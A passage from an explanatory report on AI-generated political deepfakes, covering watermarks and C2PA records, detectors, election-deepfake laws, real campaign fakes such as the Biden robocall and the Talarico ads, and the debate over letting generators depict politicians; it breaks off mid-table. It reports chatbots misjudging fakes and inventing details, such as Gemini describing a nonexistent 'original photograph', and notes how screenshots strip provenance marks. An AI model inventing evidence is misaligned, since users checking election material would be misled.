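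Signed metadata is a record stored in the file alongside the picture. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it. The generator records which tool made or edited the file, then signs the record with a secret key. Software with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. Camera makers and news organizations use the same standard for real photographs. OpenAI has attached C2PA records to its images since 2024. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and OpenAI reports in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that uploading, resizing or converting a file can also remove or break it.

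SynthID, which Google launched in 2023, marks an image by changing its pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. OpenAI added SynthID to its images on 19 May 2026 and to some of its audio on 31 July. The watermark carries less information than a C2PA record but is harder to lose. Heavy compression or filters can still defeat the detector. The EBU, the European public broadcasters' association, also saw the detector miss a Google-made image after someone photographed it on a screen (EBU 2026).

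| Mark | Usually survives | Can be lost through | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mark | Screenshots, reposting | Cropping, retouching | Anyone |
| C2PA record | Copying the original file | Screenshots, uploads, format changes | Anyone with software that supports the standard |
| SynthID | Screenshots, resizing, ordinary cropping | Heavy compression or editing, photographing a screen | Anyone with access to a matching detector |

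In July 2026, SynthID helped expose a widely shared fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. Fact-checkers at Snopes found the watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* added that people had shared the picture as screenshots, which would have removed a C2PA record.

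### What a check can prove

OpenAI previewed a public verification tool in May 2026. It accepts images and, since July, audio files, but not video. The tool looks for a SynthID watermark or a C2PA record that comes from OpenAI. If it finds either, it reports that OpenAI's tools made the file, and OpenAI says errors are rare. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because the file may have lost its marks, predate them or come from another company's generator.

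Even a positive result doesn't show whether the picture is accurate or appears in the right context. If the tool confirms that AI made the picture of Whitlock raising a Senate candidate's hand, the endorsement is probably fake. But her own office could have made the picture to announce a real endorsement.

On 7 October 2026 Google opened a website that checks images and video for SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) tested the site with a fake picture of Donald Trump and the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot. Grok had made the picture, so the site found no watermark. The site correctly warned that a generator outside the program might have made the picture, but Novak expected many people to take a missing watermark as a sign that a picture is real.

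A picture with no detected watermark may still be AI-made. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of 1,000 doubtful pictures are AI-made, that 60% of those come from generators that use the watermark, and that the detector finds it in 90% of the watermarked pictures. The detector flags 270 of the 500 fakes and misses 230, which make up nearly a third of the 730 pictures with no detected mark.

Detectors also raise false alarms. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool.

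Programs that judge a picture by its appearance, without looking for a watermark, can mistake real images for AI-generated ones. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five of these programs for NewsGuard. Overall, the programs called authentic images AI-generated 13.33% of the time, and one did so 40% of the time. A politician who wants to disown an embarrassing real photograph could cite such an error.

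### Asking a chatbot

Many people are likely to ask a chatbot about a suspicious picture before they look for a detector. In its study, the Brennan Center used AI tools to make fake election material, then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had generated. Lawrence Norden told Hendrix that some chatbots linked the pictures to real or invented events and credited them to real photographers.

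A chatbot that examines only the scene in a convincing video has little evidence that the video is AI-generated, so it needs software that reads the metadata or the watermark. Visible watermarks help because they appear in the images the chatbot examines. NewsGuard tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on videos made with Sora. Without watermarks, the chatbots failed to recognize the videos as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of cases, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026). NewsGuard found that with visible watermarks, ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Grok 30%. Grok mistook one watermark for the logo of a nonexistent broadcaster called "Sora News".

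The Brennan Center tested detection again after California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The act requires hidden marks in AI-made images, which gave chatbots more to detect. Norden said in mid-August that only Gemini had read the metadata, and that its accuracy had improved. Gemini had also become more careful, reporting what the metadata showed and advising users to consult other sources. In October, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots still weren't checking for the marks.

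Gemini has had trouble reporting watermark results reliably. In January, The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers from it about a doctored photo the White House had posted. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) reports that in July Gemini mixed up the results for different images in one conversation, and that Google has since fixed the fault. In October, Novak showed it another version of the golf course picture, made with Google's tools. Gemini correctly identified the picture as AI-made or edited, but then described an "original photograph" of Trump and Paxton from March 2024, which Novak could not find. A dedicated checker is safer because it reports the result without adding made-up details.

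### What the law requires of generator makers

California rewrote its act less than two months after it took effect. The new version, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026 and applied immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the duties of anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California:

- They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible. It has to identify the company, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content, and it must be extremely hard to remove.
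- They must offer a free tool that checks whether their system made or altered a file. They may use another company's tool for this.

Cropping, resizing and color changes don't count as alterations, so an ordinary retouched press photo of Whitlock should not need a disclosure.

The earlier version covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. It also required companies to let users add a visible label, but SB 1000 removed that requirement. California therefore never required Google to put a visible mark on every Gemini picture, and it no longer requires the company to offer one. Duties for large online platforms begin on 1 January 2027, and those for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin a year later, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

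SB 1000 can do little about models that people run themselves. If a company knows that an identifiable licensee has changed its system so that the system breaks the law, the company has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. But the company doesn't have to monitor licensees, and someone who downloads a model anonymously is hard to identify.

In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires generator makers to mark their output so that software can detect it as AI-made. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 50 also requires people and organizations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose them. Fines for breaking these rules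 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

Compliance was poor at first. In August 2026 the news site Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors at thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Midjourney and ElevenLabs. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have none. Of the six detectors they found, only one recognized every test image from its own company's generator. They tested within days of the California deadline and months before the European deadline for existing systems, so compliance may have improved since.

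### Whether platforms show the label

Most people will never upload a picture to a detector, so they depend on the platform to read the hidden mark and display a label. In autumn 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 (33%). Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The table gives the results from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

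| Platform, March 2026 | Share of AI content labeled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the autumn. Platforms still missed some AI content, partly because companies used different kinds of metadata. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models. But Instagram recognized some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by IPTC, a standards body for news media. Meta's generator used an IPTC metadata field, and Indicator found no C2PA records in its files.

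These results are for users who left the marks in place. A fraudster could post a screenshot, or use an open-weight model that adds no mark.

Platforms can use a mark without showing it to anyone. OpenAI suggests that social media companies consider provenance when deciding which civic content to recommend. That could limit the spread of a fake endorsement even if viewers ignore labels, but it could also mean that few people see a clearly marked cartoon of Whitlock.

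### What labels do to belief

Labels on pictures seem to work to some extent. According to the research review in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels generally made people less likely to believe AI-generated images. All the images in that experiment were misleading, so it couldn't show whether labels also make people doubt honest illustrations. Other researchers found that warnings about deepfakes made viewers more skeptical of both real and fake videos. People understood "AI Generated" as describing how the content was made, but took "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that it was intended to mislead, which would make those labels unfair to an honest satirist.

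Labeling written political arguments as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). More than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the messages were about equally persuasive in every group. Hedrih (2026) reported in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the messages shifted opinions by almost 10 points. This is weak evidence about fake endorsements, because an argument for paying athletes is just as good or bad if AI wrote it, while a video of Whitlock backing a candidate loses its value as evidence if she never said the words.

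Experiments with video are more directly relevant, and their results are discouraging. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offense. Many participants who were warned beforehand that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning. The three experiments were fairly small, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, but the researchers had registered their plans in advance. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes another study in which deepfakes reduced support for a politician even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks repaired only part of the damage.

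Those videos attacked someone's character, and a bad impression may outlast the claim behind it. A fake endorsement makes a simpler claim that a correction might undo more easily, although none of these experiments tested one. The correction would have to address the claim itself, for example by stating that "Governor Whitlock has not endorsed anyone in this race." A "Made with AI" label only describes how somebody produced the video. Watermarks don't contain the information voters need either, so somebody has to get it from Whitlock's office.

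## Fake endorsements and deepfake ads in real campaigns

Since 2024, fakes of public figures have reached voters by phone, on social media and in paid television ads. Investigators have rarely established which generator made them. In most cases, we can only work out whether the main companies' rules would have forbidden the request and whether their checks would probably have caught it.

### The Biden robocall

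On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It told Democrats to stay at home and save their vote for November, falsely implying that they could vote only once that year. Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had commissioned the call. Phillips's campaign denied any knowledge of it, and Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

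The voice probably came from ElevenLabs, which banned the account responsible. ElevenLabs blocked Biden's voice in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test that May, but a blocked user could have gone to a competitor. Requiring a live reading of a sentence would have been a better obstacle, because Biden himself would have had to read it.

On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them therefore generally need consent from the people they ring, as they already did for recorded messages. The rule applies even if the call isn't deceptive. If Dana Whitlock, the invented governor, sent voters a campaign message in her own cloned voice, her staff would have to meet the same requirement.

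That September, the commission fined Kramer $6 million for disguising where the calls came from. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried them, had already agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all counts. The heaviest penalty was therefore for falsifying caller ID, which a fake posted on social media would not involve.

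### Two endorsements and a withdrawal that never happened

On 18 August 2024, Donald Trump posted a set of pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, and added, "I accept!" Some showed young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, and one showed Swift dressed as Uncle Sam, urging people to vote for Trump. At least one of the pictures was originally labeled as satire. Swift replied on 10 September by endorsing Kamala Harris on Instagram. Partnership on AI quotes her as wanting to "combat misinformation" with the truth.

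No one has publicly established which generator made the pictures. At the time, OpenAI's tools refused requests that named Swift, and OpenAI's and SpaceXSI's current rules ban fake endorsements outright. A block on her name or face would have stopped only the Uncle Sam picture. The T-shirt pictures implied the same support without showing anyone famous, so a filter would have classed them as ordinary pictures of young women in slogan shirts. Requiring stylized images would not have stopped the Uncle Sam picture, which was already an illustration.

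During India's general election of April to June 2024, fake videos showed the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticizing Prime Minister Narendra Modi and backing the opposition Congress party. The makers took real footage of the actors and replaced the sound with imitations of their voices. Both men went to the police. The generator is unknown here too. Because the footage was mostly genuine, an image generator's rules would not have mattered, and the relevant safeguard was the voice service's consent check. Most companies' checks were weak then. ElevenLabs had begun its blocklist with American and British candidates, so Indian actors were unlikely to be on it.

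A few days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a video on Facebook imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, a fake version of Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, withdrew from the race, and fake versions of RTÉ journalists reported that there would be no vote. Connolly said at once that she was still a candidate and complained to the electoral commission, and Meta removed the video. She won with about 63% of the vote.

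Several rules would have forbidden the Connolly video. Sora, then three weeks old, did not allow videos of living people who had not registered their consent, and OpenAI bans using its tools to discourage voting. But a filter would have had trouble judging the script, because candidates who really do withdraw use much the same words. Only the consent rule would have made the decision easy, if the software recognized an Irish politician's face. The maker may well have used a tool with no such rule.

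### The fake James Talarico

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was a target of AI ads for most of 2026. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes the early ones. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee showed a synthetic Talarico reading aloud posts that the real Talarico had written. In June, an ad from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity showed him in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, singing about giving children hormones. He opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. The group's ads received about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, a measure of how often the ads appeared on a screen, not how many people saw them.

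The best-known ad came from Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent. It appears to show Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders, then scribbling on the Bible in crayon. The ad doesn't disclose until the 20-second mark that AI generated some of the video, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026). The script drew on things Talarico had said about God and biological sex, but it changed some of his wording and took some remarks out of context, according to *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026). This makes the ad harder to rebut than a pure invention, because Talarico couldn't deny having talked about the subject and could dispute only the wording and context.

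Texas bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, but Paxton's ad was out nearly two months before the vote.

Nobody has reported which generator made the ad. OpenAI bans deceptive synthetic media in campaigns, Midjourney bans campaign images of any kind, and ElevenLabs bans mimicking a candidate's voice, so the ad would have broken all three companies' rules. Google's rules are less clear, because they forbid impersonation "without explicit disclosure" and the ad did carry a disclosure, though a late one. A campaign with the budget of a Senate race could also hire someone to make the same video with open-weight models.

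One Talarico fake does have a known origin. On 9 June, Texas Governor Greg Abbott posted a picture of what looked like a female Talarico. Tuquero checked it with Gemini, which detected that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of it. Google's ban on insulting others did not prevent the picture, which was plainly meant to ridicule Talarico.

### Consent, labels and deception

Some candidates use AI to depict themselves. In October 2025, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York ran an ad with AI-generated scenes of him driving a subway train and trading on the stock exchange. CJR judged that Cuomo did not mean to deceive anyone, but warned that such ads make synthetic video of politicians seem normal. Nearly any company's rules on likeness would allow the scenes because Cuomo consented and they were absurd, but a ban on campaign images like Midjourney's would block them.

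Generated videos that politicians make of themselves often depict other people too. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey released a video in April 2026 of himself fighting Trump in a boxing ring. Few voters could have mistaken it for a real fight, but Sora's opt-in rule would have blocked it because Gottheimer could not consent on Trump's behalf.

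Attack ads are harder to sort because some of the carefully labeled ones contain the most misleading scenes. The examples in the table come from *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026), except for the timing of the Texas notice.

| Race in 2026 | What the fake shows | AI notice |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Senate | Abdul El-Sayed in an invented family photo, and playing a board game with a "Death to America" card | Written and spoken |
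| Pennsylvania, governor | Josh Shapiro admitting that he fast-tracked data centers after political contributions | Spoken by the fake Shapiro |
| Texas, Senate | Talarico scribbling on a Bible | On screen from 20 seconds |
| Georgia, Senate | Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments | None |

The Michigan ad has the fullest notice of the four, but its invented family photo would still mislead anyone who saw it as a still picture. The group behind it said the ad was "grounded in" El-Sayed's own statements and in documented reporting. The Georgia ads carry no notice, and state law does not require one. They attack their target's reported campaign spending on hair and makeup, which is a fair enough subject, but a viewer could easily take the salon scenes for real footage.

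All four ads attack the person they show, and no ad in Solender's survey is a fake endorsement. This fits the incentives in a well-funded race, where a sponsor has to put its name on an ad and the supposed endorser can deny the endorsement within the hour. The fake endorsements in this section came from social media, where people can share someone else's picture without taking responsibility for it.

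When an ad has no label, even journalists have to guess whether it was made with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) examined an ad that showed the Republican candidate Wesley Hunt at a polling place. It used detection tools, which it said can be wrong, and then looked for visual clues. It found blurred signs, an oddly folded American flag and unnatural movements, all errors that will become less common as generators improve.

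### How common such material is

The most complete count of AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising. The count covers ads on broadcast television, internet-connected television and websites.

| Counted through | AI-made or AI-enhanced ads | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million |
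| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| End of the campaign | – | $187 million |

The May spending figure is from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the September row is from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Solender reported the October count. The final sum is from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

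Deck adds that this was more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024, which was only $50,000 according to Shuham (2026) in the *Washington Post* story *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. The increase was certainly large, but the multiple probably exaggerates it, because the project described its count as a new line of work in May 2026 and nobody seems to have searched the 2024 ads as hard. AI-made ads took less than 2% of all campaign advertising money, based on AdImpact's estimate of more than $10 billion, which Dale Leal cites.

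The Wesleyan Media Project found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI notices and having its staff watch for signs of AI. It calls the result an undercount. In September, it found no AI notice on 69% of the ads, which accounted for 78% of the spending. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the share of ads without a notice was above 70% by October. The true share is probably higher, because ads with a notice are easy to find and a good fake without one may go undetected.

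The count also includes ads that aren't deepfakes, because it covers any ad that AI "generated or enhanced", such as one from New York in which the Tooth Fairy runs out of money. Deck reports that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Some of that gap reflects a choice by Democrats. Shuham describes a Democratic training course, taken by more than 1,000 people, that advises against making fake videos of opponents.

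*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) found much less use of AI in campaigns' own websites, posts and emails. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber identified 12,977 candidates for US offices, from mayor to senator, in elections from 2023 to 2025, and collected whatever campaign text and pictures they could find. One program scored each text from 0 (no AI help) to 1 (all AI), and another marked each picture as AI-made or not. Their main measure, "magnitude", adds up these scores, giving longer texts more weight, and divides by the amount of material. If a candidate had two equally long texts scoring 0.1 and 0.3 and eight pictures, one of them AI-made, the magnitude would be about 1.4 / 10, or 0.14. Their second measure, "modality", calculates the same score separately for websites, X posts and emails.

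The programs flagged 7.6% of 29,996 texts and 6.1% of 104,562 pictures. Magnitude rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and both chambers of state legislatures, but not between 2023 and 2024. The comparison is imperfect because only two states held regular legislative elections in 2025, compared with 44 in 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1, incumbents scored 0.014 lower than challengers, which is a tiny absolute difference but about 20% in relative terms. This may be because challengers usually have fewer staff to write and design materials, although the difference did not depend on campaign funding.

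Only one website disclosed that it contained AI-made content. The researchers also examined 505 X posts with pictures that the program had flagged, and neither the candidate nor the platform had labeled any of them. Expense reports seldom show which generator a campaign used. Of 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools, only four had paid for one that can make pictures or graphics.

The figure for pictures is uncertain. In a trial on 340 images, half of them AI-made, the program's answers matched the existing labels 78.3% of the time. It wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 real images (5.2% of all 340), or roughly one in ten. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaigns' pictures, so its false alarm rate must have been lower there, but false alarms could still account for much of the total. The program also missed about a third of the AI-made images in the trial, and such misses would lower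 the estimate. Some of the 505 unlabeled pictures may have needed no label.

Gueorguieva and colleagues left out video and audio, where impersonation does the most harm, and did not try to judge whether any of the material was deceptive. A flagged text may be just an edited paragraph on school funding. Their study therefore describes how campaigns use AI in everyday work, while the Wesleyan count covers paid ads that somebody noticed. Neither includes fakes posted by anonymous users, like the Connolly video. Earlier attempts to collect such fakes gathered few examples. In an account published by Brookings, researchers reported that their database and three others each held fewer than 100.

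### Effects on votes

Most assessments of the 2024 elections found little sign that AI fakes had changed the results. VICE reported that Britain's Alan Turing Institute had found almost no evidence of an effect on that year's European elections. Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024) found "not much clear-cut evidence" of an effect in the United States, but noted that some experts thought the full story was still unknown.

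These findings provide little evidence about 2026, because campaigns hardly used the technology in 2024 and many of its harms may not have appeared. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns, and reported that only a handful of candidates were using AI. Three of the companies had customers who agreed to buy only if the public would never find out.

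No comparable assessment of the 2026 midterms has appeared yet. Talarico won in Texas, becoming the first Democrat elected to the Senate from the state since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). His win doesn't establish that the deepfakes failed or backfired, because nobody can know how he would have done without them, and both sides spent heavily on the rest of their campaigns. Connolly's victory is inconclusive for the same reason, as is the defeat of a Louisiana mayoral candidate who named a deepfake ad as one reason he lost.

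Experiments avoid this problem by showing a fake to one randomly chosen group and not to another. They need to be very large to detect effects that could decide a close race. For a 95% confidence level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the share who would vote for the candidate anyway and d is the change in that share. If p is 0.5 and the fake moves one voter in a hundred, so that d is 0.01, then n is about 39,200 per group. Clark and Lewandowsky's deepfake experiments had at most 275 participants each. Studies of that size can show that a fake changes what people think of someone, but they can't rule out a one-point change in the vote, which is enough to swing some elections.

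Some of these ads may be aimed at existing supporters rather than undecided voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that they mainly excite online influencers who already support the candidate, which brings in followers and donations. Its example is Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles whose cartoonish videos spread widely. Influencers elsewhere in the country can share his videos even though they can't vote for him.

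### Damage to the person shown, and to the person who made it

The evidence of harm to reputations is stronger. The experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky and the study Petrova described both found damage even when viewers had reason to doubt the video. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that if you watch a public figure do something bad, the negative feelings can remain after you learn that it never happened. If that explains the damage, an AI notice at the 20-second mark comes too late to prevent it.

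The person depicted also loses time responding. In one of his own ads, Talarico walked through a warehouse full of television sets showing the attacks on him and denied them one by one, including the claim that he belonged to the Chinese Communist Party. Shuham presents this as an attempt to turn the fakes against Paxton, and it may have worked. But Talarico still spent expensive airtime on a subject his opponent chose, and a candidate for county commissioner could not have afforded such an ad.

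People who make fakes risk a backlash from voters. In a poll of 1,568 likely voters for a foundation linked to political consultants, about nine in ten called it "completely unacceptable" to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, with or without a notice. This doesn't prove that anyone lost votes, since people also tell pollsters that they dislike negative ads, and campaigns keep running them. Experiments also suggest a risk, however. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite work by Matthew Dempsey in which voters found candidates less authentic and less trustworthy after seeing a notice that AI had helped make their materials. Marketplace (2024) also covered research in which AI labels on political ads risked backfiring on the candidates who used them. The wording of the label mattered in that study. People who saw Michigan's label, which used the word "manipulated", tended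 to assume ordinary video editing, whereas Florida's label named artificial intelligence.

Labeling an ad as AI-generated may therefore hurt a campaign, while hiding the use of AI hurts it only if somebody notices. That would help explain why most of the ads carried no label.

### Doubt about real footage

Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Walker that the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss something real as a deepfake, not that fakes will dupe people. Trump did this in August 2024, a week before he posted the Swift pictures, when he claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at Detroit's airport. The photograph was genuine, and the claim was easy to disprove only because thousands of people had been there. A politician secretly recorded in a room with two other people could make the same claim, and it would be much harder to disprove.

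A generator's rules can do almost nothing about this kind of harm, because it doesn't require generated content. Signed records on authentic photographs would help more, but most photographs still lack them.

This doubt is difficult to measure. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research by Andreas Jungherr and others as showing that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media generally than to change how people see one candidate. That seems to conflict with the experiments in which a fake did hurt the politician it showed. Both effects could be real, since the experiments measured opinions soon after a single video, while distrust would build up over many. Some of the distrust is also reasonable, since a voter who saw the Talarico ads in September had good reason to question the next clip of him, even if it was genuine.

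## Satire, news and political speech

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, which he labeled as such. It paired clips of Harris with an AI copy of her voice, which described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video, and on 17 September he signed three bills against election deepfakes. Kohls sued over two of them within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running account of the case by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent him. The Los Angeles Times (2024) noted that legislators had introduced one of the bills in February, before the video appeared.

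A company that runs a generator has to take a position on such videos before anyone posts them.

### The case for drawing politicians

OpenAI stopped blocking pictures of adult public figures in March 2025. That week Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behavior, defended the decision in an essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Free-speech lawyers make overlapping arguments in court. Together, their case has four premises:

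1. Ridiculing powerful people is valuable, even when the ridicule is crude.
2. A company's employees shouldn't decide who is important enough to protect, or which jokes are worth making.
3. A generator can't read a user's intentions from a prompt.
4. Refusals do damage that nobody counts, because the refused pictures never exist.

If all four are true, a generator should draw politicians by default and refuse only when the harm is clear.

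American courts protect ridicule, at least against government restrictions. The First Amendment gives its "broadest protection" to discussion of public issues, including discussion that is unfair or in bad taste. The satire site the Babylon Bee joined Kohls's lawsuit, and the free-speech groups FIRE and TechFreedom supported the satirists on appeal in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

Jang recalls colleagues at OpenAI asking whether people really need better tools for making memes if those memes could also hurt someone. Jang came to see the question as flawed because it requires people to justify small, everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case. After a launch, OpenAI's staff keep discovering uses they had not imagined. Focusing on the worst case also hides the damage from refusals, since people rarely consider what they lose by holding a product back.

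The California case is good evidence that intent is hard to judge. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the state could not say whether Kohls's video broke California law. The state's lawyers had the finished video, its label and many months to consider the question. An image filter may have only one sentence to work from, and it must return a result while the user waits.

These premises partly conflict. Jang wanted the policy to apply equally regardless of "status", so OpenAI let anyone its models can depict opt out. But ridicule of powerful people is valuable because of their power, and a rule that ignores status lets a governor block mockery as easily as a schoolteacher can. Under American defamation law, by contrast, public officials have to prove more than private people do to win a case.

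OpenAI's employees still made decisions about what people may create. For the same launch, they chose stricter protections for people under 18 and were working on ways to distinguish hateful uses of swastikas from educational ones. The second premise is therefore a reason to make fewer such decisions, but not to stop making them.

### The case for refusing them

A caricaturist draws enormous ears, and an impressionist performs with their own face, so the audience knows not to take the scene literally. Photorealistic output lacks these cues, so the audience can judge only by the absurdity of the scene, which is slight in many political jokes.

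In Montana's 2026 primaries, Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, sent out mailers showing three candidates with pride flags and pronoun buttons. State senator Janet Ellis told KTVQ, a Billings television station, that the pictures started from real images of the candidates. Drew reports in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* that two of the people shown were lawmakers running in Republican primaries. Voters who knew the lawmakers' records might have recognized a jab at Republicans whom Bartel considered too liberal, but others would have seen what looked like a photograph of a legislator waving a pride flag, with no metadata to check because the mailer was on paper.

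Labeling a parody helps only until it is reposted without the label, which anyone can do. At least one of the pictures Donald Trump shared that supposedly showed Taylor Swift's support for him was originally labeled as satire.

When people misunderstand satire, the person shown also suffers most of the harm. The politician has to spend time and money on denials, as James Talarico did in Texas, while the satirist may gain an audience. American law already recognizes some of these harms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, defended one of California's laws in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025). It compared the law to existing bans on impersonating officials and misusing someone's likeness, but conceded that the law went further.

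### What each side can answer

Defenders of satire reply that deepfakes are less different from other misinformation than they seem. In a lawsuit over a similar law in Hawaii, the satirists' expert argued that written misinformation can also be convincing, memorable and quick to spread, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Governments generally leave written falsehoods about politicians to fact-checkers, opponents and defamation suits rather than banning them. Hawaii's expert agreed that teaching people to judge media makes them less likely to believe deepfakes, but objected mainly that it takes more resources than a ban.

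The evidence for this reply is mixed. In the California case, the plaintiffs' expert named Grok and X's Community Notes as fact-checking tools that already work on a large scale. NewsGuard later found that Grok failed to recognize most Sora videos without a watermark. In the research Petrova described, fact-checks repaired only part of the damage a fake did to a politician. Corrections probably work better for a presidential candidate, whom many journalists follow, than for a county commissioner.

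Supporters of restriction can answer that a refusal or a label doesn't silence anyone. A comedian whose request ChatGPT refuses can still draw a cartoon or hire an impressionist. Ellis, who sponsored Montana's law, said that it "just requires disclosure", and a spokesman for Newsom told Fortune (2024) that satire was "alive and well in California".

Larger labels interfere more with a joke. Hawaii required a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout a video, in letters as large as any other text. Audio needed a spoken disclaimer at the beginning and the end, which would ruin most thirty-second parodies. Kohls's lawyers said the California label would not fit on his videos. Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reported that the judge agreed compulsory labels would "kill the joke". A small tag like the one Kohls chose for himself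 is much less of a burden, but easier to miss or crop out.

### Four rules and three requests

Suppose an election is a month away. Dana Whitlock, the invented governor, is on the ballot and the president isn't. Three honest users want the following:

- a cartoon of the president as a toddler who won't leave the sandbox
- a realistic parody ad in which Whitlock promises to end flooding by renaming the river
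- a photorealistic news illustration of Whitlock testifying to a flood inquiry, which really happened, but behind closed doors

The table shows what they would get under four possible rules.

| Rule | Cartoon | Parody ad | News illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all public figures | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
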